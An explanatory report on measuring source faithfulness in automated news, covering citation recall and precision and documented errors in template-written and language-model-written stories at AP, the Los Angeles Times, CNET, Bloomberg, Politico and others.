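# Source faithfulness in automated news: what newsroom deployments show about evaluating AI agents that summarise

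## What does it mean for a news summary to be faithful to its sources?

Automated journalism is news text that software produces, either by filling templates with data or by running a language model. *Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) traces machine-written weather forecasts back more than two decades. Company earnings and sports reports followed in the 2010s, and newsrooms in Norway began publishing summaries written by language models in 2023. All such text is based on existing material, such as a table of match results, a reporter's finished article or a set of web pages. Source faithfulness means that the source supports every claim in the summary, whether or not the source is right. Newsrooms have little research to help them measure it. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) found many studies of how journalists use AI but few of how to evaluate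 the tools.

### From templates to agents

A template system turns a data record into a short story by using fixed rules to insert values from the record into pre-written sentences. CJR's *Deconstructing stories* (2024) likens the method to the word game Mad Libs. The rules select different sentences depending on whether earnings rose, fell or stayed flat, and they also determine word choice. When the BBC automated its coverage of the 2019 British general election, its staff had to decide which margins counted as a "very narrow" win and which as an "enormous" one. The Associated Press, an American news agency, used to write about 300 earnings reports a quarter by hand. With data from Zacks Investment Research and software from the company Automated Insights, AP expected to publish up to 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism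 school, limits the method to fact-based stories for which clean, structured and reliable data exist. Faithfulness is easy to define for such stories, since it requires only that every number match its field in the record and every adjective fall on the right side of its threshold.

A language model that receives a text has no such rules. It turns an article into a shorter version in its own sentences. Diakopoulos calls this abstractive summarisation, as opposed to extractive summarisation, which copies the most representative sentences from the original. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes how this currently works at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily. After a reporter finishes a story, a model writes a short version, which the reporter checks and then an editor does. The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK does much the same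 with a model from OpenAI, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*, and puts the result under the headline as a few bullet points. In both newsrooms, each summary has a single source, chosen by a person.

In agentic summarization, a language model is given only a question or a topic. It searches for, opens and selects sources over several steps, then writes a summary with citations. A deep research agent is the long-form version, which searches the web at length and writes a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how three open-source systems divide the work. A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a researcher turns the condensed material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. The orchestrator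 may therefore cite a page after reading only a note based on a summary of it.

Some products fall in between. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reports that the newspaper has been showing a small share of its visitors a search page with AI-generated summaries. *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that the software picks the articles, but only from the newspaper's own journalism. That restriction helps ensure the quality of the sources, but it does not guarantee that the summary matches them.

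### Faithfulness and truth

A summary's faithfulness to its source is separate from its truth. Suppose a fire brigade's bulletin says that a warehouse fire injured three people, but the brigade miscounted and the real number was four. A summary of the bulletin that reports three injuries would be faithful but false, and one that reports four would be true but unfaithful.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
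| **Faithful to the bulletin** | "The fire began on Tuesday night." | "The fire injured three people." The summary repeats the brigade's miscount. |
| **Not faithful to the bulletin** | "The warehouse stored furniture." It did, but the bulletin does not mention it. | "The fire killed a guard." Nobody died, and the bulletin mentions no death. |

Comparing the summary with the bulletin cannot reveal the miscount, which would take a second source or a phone call by a reporter to find. The comparison does reveal the furniture, but people disagree about whether that is an error.

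*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary said the election was in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article. The BBC journalist's one-sentence introduction also added the year. Maynez and colleagues call any such addition a hallucination, the usual word in this research for content that the source does not support, but they would accept one that is accurate and improves the summary. They point out that a good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game.

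Their own data gave reason for caution. Annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the details that models had added from outside the article were wrong. The models dated from 2020, and today's have far more factual knowledge, so the 90% figure is no guide to current systems. The better argument for the strict standard is that readers can check whether a summary meets it. A reader who doesn't find a fact in the cited source cannot tell whether it is a correct addition or an invention, and a system that adds a true fact can cite a page that contains it.

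Researchers now measure faithfulness to sources separately from truth. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, distinguishes hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same, because judging truth requires an outside authority, whereas judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, Wu, Zhu and colleagues have a checking model give one verdict on whether the cited page supports a claim and another on whether the claim is correct. The model may search for further evidence to decide whether the claim is correct, but that evidence cannot make up for a cited page that doesn't support it. The model's instructions also state that "Unsupported by acquired material is NOT false."

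"Faithful" also has a stricter meaning. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and the model relied on the document to write it. If a model writes a sentence from memory and then attaches a page that happens to agree, the citation is unfaithful by this definition. Source faithfulness is a weaker property that doesn't depend on how the sentence was produced, so checking it requires only the summary and the source.

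### How a claim loses its support

A claim is the smallest statement in a text that a reader can check on its own, and a sentence often contains more than one. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", which contains one claim about glass and one about plastic. A claim is unsupported if its source contradicts it, does not contain it, or states it in a materially different form.

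The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) sorts unsupported content into two groups. If an article reports that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which they rejected it contradicts the source. A sentence about Chinese trials of a Covid vaccine is simply absent from the article, which can neither confirm nor refute it. For news a finer division is more useful, and the article about Goldsmith illustrates most of it:

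- Invented. One summary called the candidate "Nigel" Goldsmith. No Nigel appears in the article.
- Distorted. The same summary had him elected mayor of London. He had won his party's primary.
- Given to the wrong person. Another summary made Sadiq Khan a former mayor and the newly chosen candidate. The article has Boris Johnson as mayor, Goldsmith as the choice, and Khan as his likely Labour rival.
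- Out of date. The article calls Johnson the current mayor. A digest that repeated this today, in the present tense, would turn a statement about one moment into a statement about another.
- Joined from sources that do not belong together. Each source supplies half of the claim and neither contains the whole. Wu and colleagues found a close relative of this error in a report on removing alcohol from wine. It described one device, the spinning cone column, and cited for its operating conditions a study of a different process called GoLo.

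Omission is not on the list. The development editor of Bergens Tidende estimates that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing main point. A summary that leaves out the main point is poor, but the source may still support every claim in it. Omission makes a summary unfaithful when it changes the meaning of a claim that remains, as when "voted to study a rise" is shortened to "voted for a rise".

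### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores summarise these judgements. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Liu and colleagues defined both measures this way and had 34 people read the answers of four search engines in early 2023. For each sentence, the readers asked whether they could honestly put "According to the cited webpages" in front of it. Under the study's rules, nearly everything needed support, even "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions were mainly a system's remarks about itself and questions to the user. The engines averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision.

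The two scores can differ widely. An answer that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. In a milder example from Liu and colleagues, three statements carry eight citations. The sources fully support all three statements, so recall is 3/3, but only three of the citations count towards precision, so precision is 3/8.

Citations that support only part of a sentence need a separate rule. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Liu and colleagues give both citations credit, provided that no single page would have been enough. *Wyvern* (2026), a system that generates reports, scores each claim separately and is slightly stricter. A citation that does not support the claim alone earns credit only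 if the other citations fail to support the claim without it. Under this rule, citing a third page that only repeated the point about cholesterol would lower precision, because either cholesterol citation could then be removed without losing support for the claim.

Names for citation measures vary between works. Hirsch and colleagues treat citation recall as the standard measure for deep research. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses "citation accuracy", a measure of precision taken from DeepResearch Bench, a common set of research tasks. It is the percentage of citations that correctly support their claims. Software now does most of the evaluation, using either an entailment check, which tests whether a passage alone establishes a claim, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output.

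An invented example shows the arithmetic. According to the source, a town council voted 5–4 on 3 March to study a 12% rise in water charges, and the mayor abstained. An agent's digest of the meeting makes five claims:

| Claim in the digest | Cites the source? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5–4 on 3 March. | Yes | Yes |
| It raised water charges by 12%. | Yes | No. It voted to study a rise. |
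| The mayor backed the rise. | Yes | No. She abstained. |
| A quotation from the mayor | Yes | No. The source does not quote her. |
| The rise starts in June. | No | No. The source gives no starting date. |

One of the five claims that need support has it, so citation recall is 1/5, or 20%. One of the four citations supports its claim, so citation precision is 1/4, or 25%.

The scores do not always track the digest's accuracy. If the agent deleted the citations from the three false claims about the vote and the mayor, precision would rise to 1/1 and recall would stay at 1/5, but the digest would be no better. If it merged its opening claims into one sentence, "The council voted 5–4 on 3 March to raise water charges by 12%", an evaluator who counted sentences would find no supported statement, and both scores would drop to zero. If the council did adopt the rise at a later meeting, with effect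 from June, the last claim would be true, but the scores would not change.

### Format, link and freshness

Surface metrics take less work than checking faithfulness because they don't compare claims with the source's contents. A format check tests whether the required parts are present, such as a headline, a date and a citation after each item. A link check tests whether the cited address opens, and a freshness check tests whether the source is recent enough for the task.

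Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use the first two in a test of deep research agents. They instruct each agent to follow a citation format and count a run as a success only if it yields valid citations. Their link check scores an address 1 if it returns readable content and 0 if the request ends in an error, a timeout or a block. Wu and colleagues give an example of a freshness check in which the problem was a source that was too new, because the task allowed only research from before May 2024. One report relied on a study whose reference gave only the year. The publisher's metadata dated the study to 27 September 2024, so the breach could be confirmed without reading its findings, and the report's score for keeping to the time limit fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

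Onweller and colleagues also run a relevance check, in which a judge model opens the source and checks whether it addresses the same topic as the claim. This tests more than the surface metrics do, but an invented quotation from the mayor about water charges would still pass if the source was a report of the council's vote on water charges. Only their fact check tests whether the source supports the claim. It gives a citation 0 if the source contradicts the claim, lacks it or leaves it uncertain.

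## How do template-written news stories go wrong?

Template systems rarely invent anything, because the numbers they print come from a data record or from calculations on it. When a published story is wrong, usually the record contains an error or something has happened that the rules' writers did not foresee. The best-documented cases come from the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and the American newspaper chain Gannett.

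### From a record to a sentence

Suppose a template system receives this record about an invented company, Norvale Foods:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Earnings per share, second quarter | 30 cents |
| Earnings per share, a year earlier | 24 cents |
| Analysts' average forecast | 28 cents |
| Share price on 1 January | $50 |
| Latest share price | $55 |

The software first works out what the record only implies. Earnings are 2 cents a share, or about 7%, above the forecast, and the share price has risen 10% since January. Rules then sort these results into categories. Earnings within 1% of the forecast might count as matching it, and anything further away as beating or missing it. Other rules put the comparison with the forecast in the headline and the share price at the end. Finally, the software takes a pre-written sentence for each category and inserts the values:

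> Norvale Foods beats second-quarter forecasts. The company earned 30 cents per share, up from 24 cents a year earlier. Analysts expected 28 cents. Norvale shares have risen 10% since the beginning of the year.

Wordsmith, the Automated Insights software that AP uses, adds variety to this method. The journalism magazine Nieman Reports annotated a Wordsmith story in 2015, showing that the software picks verbs partly at random, with "beats" more likely than "tops", and takes descriptions such as "Memphis, Tennessee-based company" from a separate database. The number of rules grows quickly once a story compares several things. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (2017) describes a system for reporting American election forecasts that ended up with close to 1,000 stored sentences and 442 rules connecting them to the data.

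Every claim about Norvale follows from the record, so the story is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the rules are right. The first version of the rules often contains mistakes. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, used a similar system to write profiles of 52,000 schools, and most of the early drafts contained errors. The most common error was a figure in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers changed the code so that the same mistake would not recur in other profiles.

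### The Associated Press's earnings stories

Before automation, AP's business reporters aimed to get 130 words onto the wire, the agency's feed to other news outlets, within 15 to 20 minutes of a company's announcement. Lou Ferrara, an AP managing editor, began testing automation in December 2012, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. A team of five reporters compared automated drafts with the companies' press releases and checked everything from spelling to calculations.

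The system went live in July 2014. For the first quarter, editors checked every story for errors in the data and the text before release. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Philana Patterson, who oversaw the project, said that testing had turned up "a fair number of errors", which AP and its two suppliers then worked to prevent from recurring. In October 2014, stories began going straight to the wire. By January 2015 AP was producing about 3,000 a quarter, many of them "without human intervention", Patterson said (Huffington Post, 2015). The figure reached 3,700 later that year.

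Reporters always added their own work to the stories on 80 companies, and editors reviewed those on another 220. AP still published roughly nine stories in ten without an editor reading them first. Many were about companies that few journalists followed. IR Impact's *Automated earnings coverage leads to trading volume increase, says report* (2017) describes a study by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington that found 57% of the companies AP now covered had received no coverage before. Trading in the shares increased after the coverage began, which suggests that investors were acting on the stories.

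AP said that errors had fallen and that the remaining ones came from the data. Zacks employs people to enter numbers from company filings and press releases, and they sometimes mistype or transpose digits. Patterson told Nieman Reports that only two published errors had come from the algorithm, but she declined to give an exact error rate.

Ferrara put the share of earnings stories with errors at about 7% before automation and about 1% after it, according to the Tow Center's *Potentials*, a chapter of the *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016). These figures are a manager's estimates from an interview, with no account of how AP counted. Even if they are right, the number of faulty stories may have grown, because automation raised AP's output from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to 3,700. At those rates, faulty stories would have risen from about 21 a quarter to 37.

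Graefe also searched the web for corrections to stories by Automated Insights and got thousands of results. Most concerned small matters, such as where a company has its headquarters or when its quarter ends. The results don't refute the 1% figure, because dozens of websites may carry the same AP correction. But they do show that "wrong data" includes errors in basic company details as well as mistyped profits. If a company moved its headquarters last year, every story will give the old location until someone updates the database.

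Graefe's experience supports AP's diagnosis but suggests that AP's low error rate would be hard to match. He worked on the election system, which published 21,928 articles between April and November 2016 without anyone checking them first. The most common errors again came from the data, which the project collected automatically from other websites. If one of those sites changed its layout, the data could be corrupted or missing. The team did not measure its error rate but expected it to be high, especially early on. It also struggled to tell whether an error came from the original data, the transfer or the algorithm, which any tally of data and software errors, including AP's, has to establish.

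### The Netflix share split

On 15 July 2015, Netflix reported its second-quarter earnings and its shares began trading after a seven-for-one split. The split gave shareholders six extra shares for each one they owned, and made each share worth a seventh of the old price. Someone with one share at $700 would then have seven at $100, still worth $700 in total. Software that compares only the two share prices will calculate a fall of 86%, although the shareholder has lost nothing.

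AP's automated story compared the share price with the price at the start of the year without adjusting for a seven-for-one split. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the story's claim that the shares "have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". Each share was worth 29% of the original price, but investors now held seven for every one they had started with. Their investment was therefore worth 203% of its original value, so it had roughly doubled.

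The headline, which said that Netflix had missed Wall Street's forecasts, was wrong for the same reason. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explains that the AP story compared earnings of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. Divided by seven to match the new shares, the forecast was about 4.6 cents, so Netflix had beaten it.

An editor who checked each of these numbers separately might have found nothing wrong, because the errors appeared only when the software compared them. Patterson blamed the input, telling Nieman Reports, "If the data's bad you get a bad story." Graefe blamed the algorithm for not recognising the split. Either a better feed or a better rule would have prevented the error, so whether to blame the data or the software depends partly on how errors are classified.

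Netflix (2015) had announced the split on 23 June, three weeks ahead, and given the date on which trading at the new price would begin. Wordsmith had no built-in warning for unusual results. AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online at outlets that had already published it.

A human reporter's version had more accurate numbers. Liedtke, in *Correction*, reported that earnings were 2 cents a share above the forecast and that the stock had more than doubled that year. But AP had to correct this story too, because it originally said that the stock had split the week before.

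The problem seen with the 2015 software recurred in November 2025. When Netflix split its shares again, Yahoo Finance and Apple's Stocks app showed the share price falling by more than 90% (Grothaus, 2025, *Don't panic*).

### Quakebot and the earthquake of 1925

Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times's program for writing about earthquakes, uses email alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earth science agency. If an earthquake exceeds a set size, Quakebot copies the details into a template and saves the story as a draft. The newspaper told the media ethics news site iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each story before publication and that the USGS is the only source.

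This review failed in May 2015. Sensors in northern California picked up signals from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and the USGS mistakenly reported three earthquakes in California, with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. Earthquakes of that size would have caused significant local damage, yet nobody had felt them. According to the Tow Center, the editor trusted the algorithm, and the newspaper published a story about each one.

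The better-known error began when a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the USGS that its database gave the wrong location for the city's 1925 earthquake, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). Researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the record, which accidentally triggered an alert on 21 June 2017 about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara. The email system had also changed the year, so the alert gave the date as 29 June 2025, exactly 100 years after the real earthquake.

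Quakebot turned the alert into a story, which the newspaper retracted 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). The story gave the same magnitude as the alert but presented the earthquake as breaking news, when the alert placed it eight years in the future. Whoever wrote the template presumably assumed that every alert describes something that has just happened. The newspaper said that an editor always sees such stories before publication, but it called the accompanying tweet "automated", so it is unclear whether an editor saw this one.

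BBC News' *California earthquake alarm sounded* reported that the date kept most newsrooms that received the email from reacting to it directly. Journalists had other reasons to doubt it. The earthquake never appeared on the USGS website, and the Associated Press' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* noted that nobody was posting about having felt it, although millions of people would have. The alerts also carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. The USGS later required a person to confirm such alerts.

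### Gannett's unfilled placeholders

In August 2023 the Columbus Dispatch, a Gannett newspaper in Ohio, was publishing school sports reports produced by software from Lede AI. One report on a boys' soccer game named both schools and gave the score as 2–1, but printed the bracketed placeholders WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT where the teams' mascots belonged. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reported that the Dispatch's own rules required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. A Gannett spokesperson did not answer when Axios asked whether newsrooms had reviewed the reports.

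A simple format check would have caught this error, either by searching the finished text for brackets or by blocking the story while a field was empty. Graefe's election system had such filters and produced no article when certain data were missing.

The score is harder to check. The reports used results that members of the public had submitted to ScoreStream, according to TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback*. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Lede AI defended its product much as AP had defended Wordsmith, saying that the content is accurate as long as the data is. That assurance is weaker when anyone can submit the data. AP had a milder version of this problem in 2015, when it planned automated stories on lower-division college sports. The Tow Center's *Limitations* recounts that coaches often entered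 the statistics themselves, without strict verification, and that the data contained errors.

Gannett paused the programme after readers mocked the reports on social media, as much for their stilted phrases as for the missing mascots. Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* quotes a notice Gannett added to the articles about errors in "coding, programming or style". Readers could see those errors without knowing anything about the game. If someone had submitted 2–1 for a match that ended 3–1, only people who had been there would have noticed. The public record of template errors therefore probably overstates the share that are easy to spot.

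### Checking the input

Comparing these stories with their records would have found little, since most of the false claims agreed with the data. Newsrooms have to test the record itself, before the template turns it into a story. Each of the following checks is simple to program, and each leaves a gap:

| Check | Example of a rule | What it would have stopped | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
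| Missing values | Write nothing if a required field is empty. | The Dispatch's soccer report | A wrong score |
| Range limit | Hold the story if the share price has moved by more than 50% this year. | The Netflix story | A smaller distortion from a two-for-one split |
| Date logic | Accept only earthquakes from the past hour, and none from the future. | The earthquake of 1925 | The false alarms of May 2015 |
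| Second source | Look for reports from people who felt the shaking. | Both Quakebot errors | An error that both sources share |

A range limit can miss a stock split if the share price has also risen. If a share rises from $100 to $160 and then splits two for one, the new price of $80 looks like a 20% fall, although the investment has gained 60%. The 50% limit would let this through. It works better alongside a calendar of announced splits or a check that the figures are consistent. For example, Netflix's profit of $26.3 million, at 6 cents a share, implies about 438 million shares. According to Fortune (2015), the same profit would have been 42 cents a share before the split, which implies about 63 million. A sevenfold increase in the number of shares strongly suggests that the old and new per-share figures shouldn't be compared directly.

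Date checks need both a lower and an upper limit. A programmer might require only that an earthquake be less than an hour old, calculating its age by subtracting its date from the current time. The alert of June 2017 would have passed this check because the calculated age would have been about minus eight years. The rule has to require an age between zero and one hour.

Graefe proposed using Twitter as a second source for earthquakes, with Quakebot publishing automatically once the number of tweets from an area passed a threshold. A USGS account that tracked the word "earthquake" in several languages showed zero tweets per minute during the false alarms of May 2015 and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan. But in 2017 the false alert itself set off dozens of automated tweets, which could have pushed a simple count past the threshold. Counting only tweets sent before the alert would exclude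 most of these and still include real reports, since people who feel a large earthquake usually post before the official notice arrives. A lack of tweets would still be weak evidence of a false alarm in an empty desert, where there is no one to post.

When a check fails, the system can hold the story for an editor to review. This need not add much work. If the rules stopped 2% of AP's 3,700 stories, editors would have 74 to read each quarter, or a little over one per working day, although earnings reports tend to arrive in clusters. Some of these stories would be correct, because the company's shares really had collapsed, and they would be published a few minutes late.

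Random spot checks can't replace holding back unusual stories. Tom Kent, then AP's standards editor, recommended that editors read every story at first and move to occasional spot checks once errors are rare enough, according to the Tow Center's *For News Organizations*. Suppose editors read a random 5% of 3,700 stories, of which 1% contain an error. They would read 185 stories and could expect to find about two of the 37 faulty ones. The sample would help them estimate the error rate, but most of the errors would still reach readers.

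Quakebot also shows that an editor's approval alone is a weak safeguard. An editor who sees a tidy draft has little reason to doubt the data. A held story should therefore come with the reason for the hold, such as "event date is in the future" or "share count has risen sevenfold", so that the editor knows what to look up. Newsrooms can test the holds and the editor's review together by feeding in records with deliberate errors, and the same method suits AI agents.

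### Template stories in 2025 and 2026

The Associated Press (AP) still issues short earnings stories. On 3 February 2026, a local news site in Nebraska carried one credited to AP and headlined "National Research: Q4 Earnings Snapshot". The prose of AP's automated stories has changed little over the years. The FedEx story that Nieman Reports annotated in 2015 and a later AP story about Netflix, on a quarter in which the company earned $937.8 million, both contain the sentence "The results did not meet Wall Street expectations" and name the same two suppliers, Automated Insights and Zacks. AP has since added automated previews and recaps of some sports, according to its *Applying automation in the newsroom*. It is unclear what limits AP now places on unusual records.

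Fixed rules still have commercial value elsewhere. Paradium.AI has bought InfoSentience, whose software uses a deterministic method to turn financial and sports data into text, according to Pulse 2.0's *Paradium.AI Acquires InfoSentience To Scale Automated Data-Driven Content Across Finance And Sports*.

Reuters uses two in-house tools for financial news: Lynx Insight, which analyses financial data in real time, and Fact Genie, which processes company press releases. According to Talking Biz News, they help Reuters publish some alerts in six to eight seconds, but this speed makes accuracy harder. Press releases are also less orderly than the records Zacks prepares for AP, so software has to find the right figures in the prose before their range or date can be checked. Eight seconds is too short to phone the company and confirm a figure.

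## What do the corrections to AI-written articles and summaries show?

When a template story was wrong, the data behind it was usually wrong too. In the best-documented cases involving language models since 2022, the source was mostly correct but the published text departed from it. Some of these texts were articles that software had drafted. Others were summaries of journalists' finished articles, which ought to be easier to produce, since everything the summary needs is in the article.

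### CNET's finance explainers

From November 2022, the American technology site CNET published 77 short explainers on personal finance, drafted by what it called an "internally designed AI engine". Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that editors produced an outline, the engine wrote a draft, and editors then expanded and edited it, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. She also said that an editor with "topical expertise" had checked every story, according to a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

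One explainer was called "What Is Compound Interest?" It gave the standard formula, which in tidier notation is:

> balance = deposit × (1 + r/m)^(m × t)

Here r is the yearly interest rate, m is the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t is the number of years. The article's example was a deposit of $10,000 at 3%, with interest added once a year. After one year the formula gives $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300, which the article said savers would "earn". But that balance includes the original $10,000 deposit. The saver earns only $300, so the article's figure was about 34 times the actual interest.

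Software that recalculated the figure would have missed the error, because $10,300 is the right answer to a different question. An editor who glanced at the sum might have missed it for the same reason. Gizmodo reported at least five significant inaccuracies in the article, including a similar mistake in a second example and a false statement about how often one-year savings certificates pay interest.

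The website Futurism spotted the errors. CNET's correction, dated 16 January 2023, came four days after the article appeared, according to InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*. Vice noted that the correction came less than an hour after Guglielmo published a defence of the programme.

CNET then audited all 77 stories and corrected 41, or 53%. Guglielmo said a "small number" needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, vague wording or transposed numbers. The people who typed in AP's earnings data sometimes transposed numbers too. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that some articles also needed edits for plagiarism. CNET paused the tool.

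As far as CNET described the process, the engine wrote the explainers from an outline rather than a source document. Editors therefore had no source to check them against, and could find an error only by knowing the subject or looking it up. The CNET case is weak evidence of how well models summarise, but it shows a good deal about what editors overlook.

### Hoodline's murder suspect

Hoodline, a local news site run by Impress3, based an article on an X post from the district attorney's office of San Mateo County, California, which said that a local man would have to answer murder charges. The article put the title "San Mateo County District Attorney" in front of the defendant's name, so the county's chief prosecutor appeared to be the accused. The AI Incident Database's *Impress3* page dates the incident to 8 October 2024.

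Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* gives a Bluesky user's convincing explanation of the error. X shows the account's name above each post. Here the name was "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the post began with the defendant's name. If software drops the line break between the post's author and its subject, the result looks like a job title followed by the name of the person who holds it, even though every word comes from the source.

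After Techdirt's article, Hoodline added an editor's note blaming a "typo" that "unfortunately changed the meaning", according to the AI Incident Database. "Typo" is a poor description of what seems to have happened, and the note gave readers no reason to think the next post would be more accurate.

The article would have passed any surface metric, because it attributed the news to the correct official account and the post was recent. But it said the district attorney's office had helped arrest the district attorney, which should have raised doubts. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county and found the story in Google News, at first wondered whether the office had handed the case to another prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest. He had also missed the small "AI" label beside the byline. A search for the district attorney's name, Stephen Wagstaffe, would have shown whether the story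 was true.

### Bloomberg's bullet points

Bloomberg News began putting AI-generated bullet-point summaries at the top of its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One of these was on a 26 March article about President Trump's tariffs on cars. The article correctly reported that he would announce them as soon as that day, but the summary was wrong about when a broader set of tariffs would follow.

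The Washington Times (2025) found further examples. The summary of an article about the sale of steel mills wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Bloomberg took down another summary because it did not attribute a statement about when tariffs would begin. The date may have been right, but "tariffs begin in April, an official said" is a weaker claim than "tariffs begin in April" because it allows for the official being mistaken. The notice for a third summary cited only an "inaccuracy", so readers who had already seen the summary could not tell from the notice what was wrong.

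Bloomberg said its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. But staff told Darcy (2025), in *Bloomberg and the Bots*, that they could not stop the software from publishing errors.

Siegler recalls in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* that Apple had already adjusted and finally switched off its own AI news summaries after they produced "a ton of nonsense". Apple ran the model but hadn't done the reporting, so a newsroom that saw a bad summary of its own story couldn't simply edit it. Apple's errors are also harder to count than Bloomberg's, because withdrawing a feature protects readers without producing a list of what was wrong.

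### Politico's Live Summaries and Report Builder

Politico, an American political news company, published AI text that no editor had read. Its Live Summaries appeared on the homepage during the Democratic convention in August 2024 and that year's vice-presidential debate. Report Builder, a tool for Politico Pro subscribers, answered questions with reports of about 500 words that drew on Politico's archive and cited its journalists' articles.

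Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant on the live feature. One entry misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico removed it without a correction. Another repeated JD Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", which Politico's rules forbid its writers to use. The second complaint is different in kind because the entry was faithful to its source.

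Report Builder made worse mistakes. Ariel Wittenberg, a Politico reporter who chairs the staff union, asked it about the impact of President Biden's oil policies. The page-and-a-half answer described only Trump's policies. It ended with citations to real articles by her colleagues, and she worried that subscribers would think the reporters had confused the two presidents.

*Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reproduces the tool's answer to a question about what two non-existent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The answer had the basket weavers campaigning over a data privacy proposal and the plumbers over the No Tax on Tips Act. Both measures were real, and the answer described the tips bill in detail, including its sponsor and its $25,000 limit, and included a citation for the passage on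 privacy. A page about the privacy proposal would pass a relevance check but could not support the claim that a non-existent guild was lobbying over it.

Subscribers are unlikely to ask about left-handed plumbers, but they might well ask about a real trade association that Politico has never covered, and an invented answer about it would be much harder to recognise.

In a third error, an early version of the tool wrote that Republicans in Indiana were considering a special session "with the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. The Supreme Court had already overturned Roe in 2022, and Politico had broken the news months in advance. An article from those months could have supported every word of the sentence, so a judge model that compared the two without checking the date might have approved it. Politico's product team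 later fixed the error.

Politico's management did not claim that the output was accurate. MediaPost's *AI Fail* reports that the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, argued at an arbitration hearing in July 2025 that the usual standards did not apply because Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom". The company also told Tani that the tool was a beta test and that subscribers were "thrilled" with it.

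The arbitrator sided with the union in November 2025. He found that Politico had broken its contract by introducing both products without notice, bargaining or human oversight, and that it had left factual errors in Live Summaries uncorrected, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes his description of some Report Builder material as "erroneous and even absurd". Ponsford (2025) reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's leaders said they respected the decision. In 2026 the company agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

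Most of this account comes from the winning side, and the arbitrator was ruling on a labour contract, not measuring how often the tools were wrong. His finding is still unusual evidence, because a neutral party heard both sides and concluded that Politico had left known types of error uncorrected on its homepage. A count of Politico's corrections would not include those errors.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

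The Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast in its app in December 2025. Listeners choose the topics, the length and the AI hosts, and software turns the newspaper's journalism into a script. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours of the launch, staff had found mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotations, and passages that presented a source's view as the newspaper's own position.

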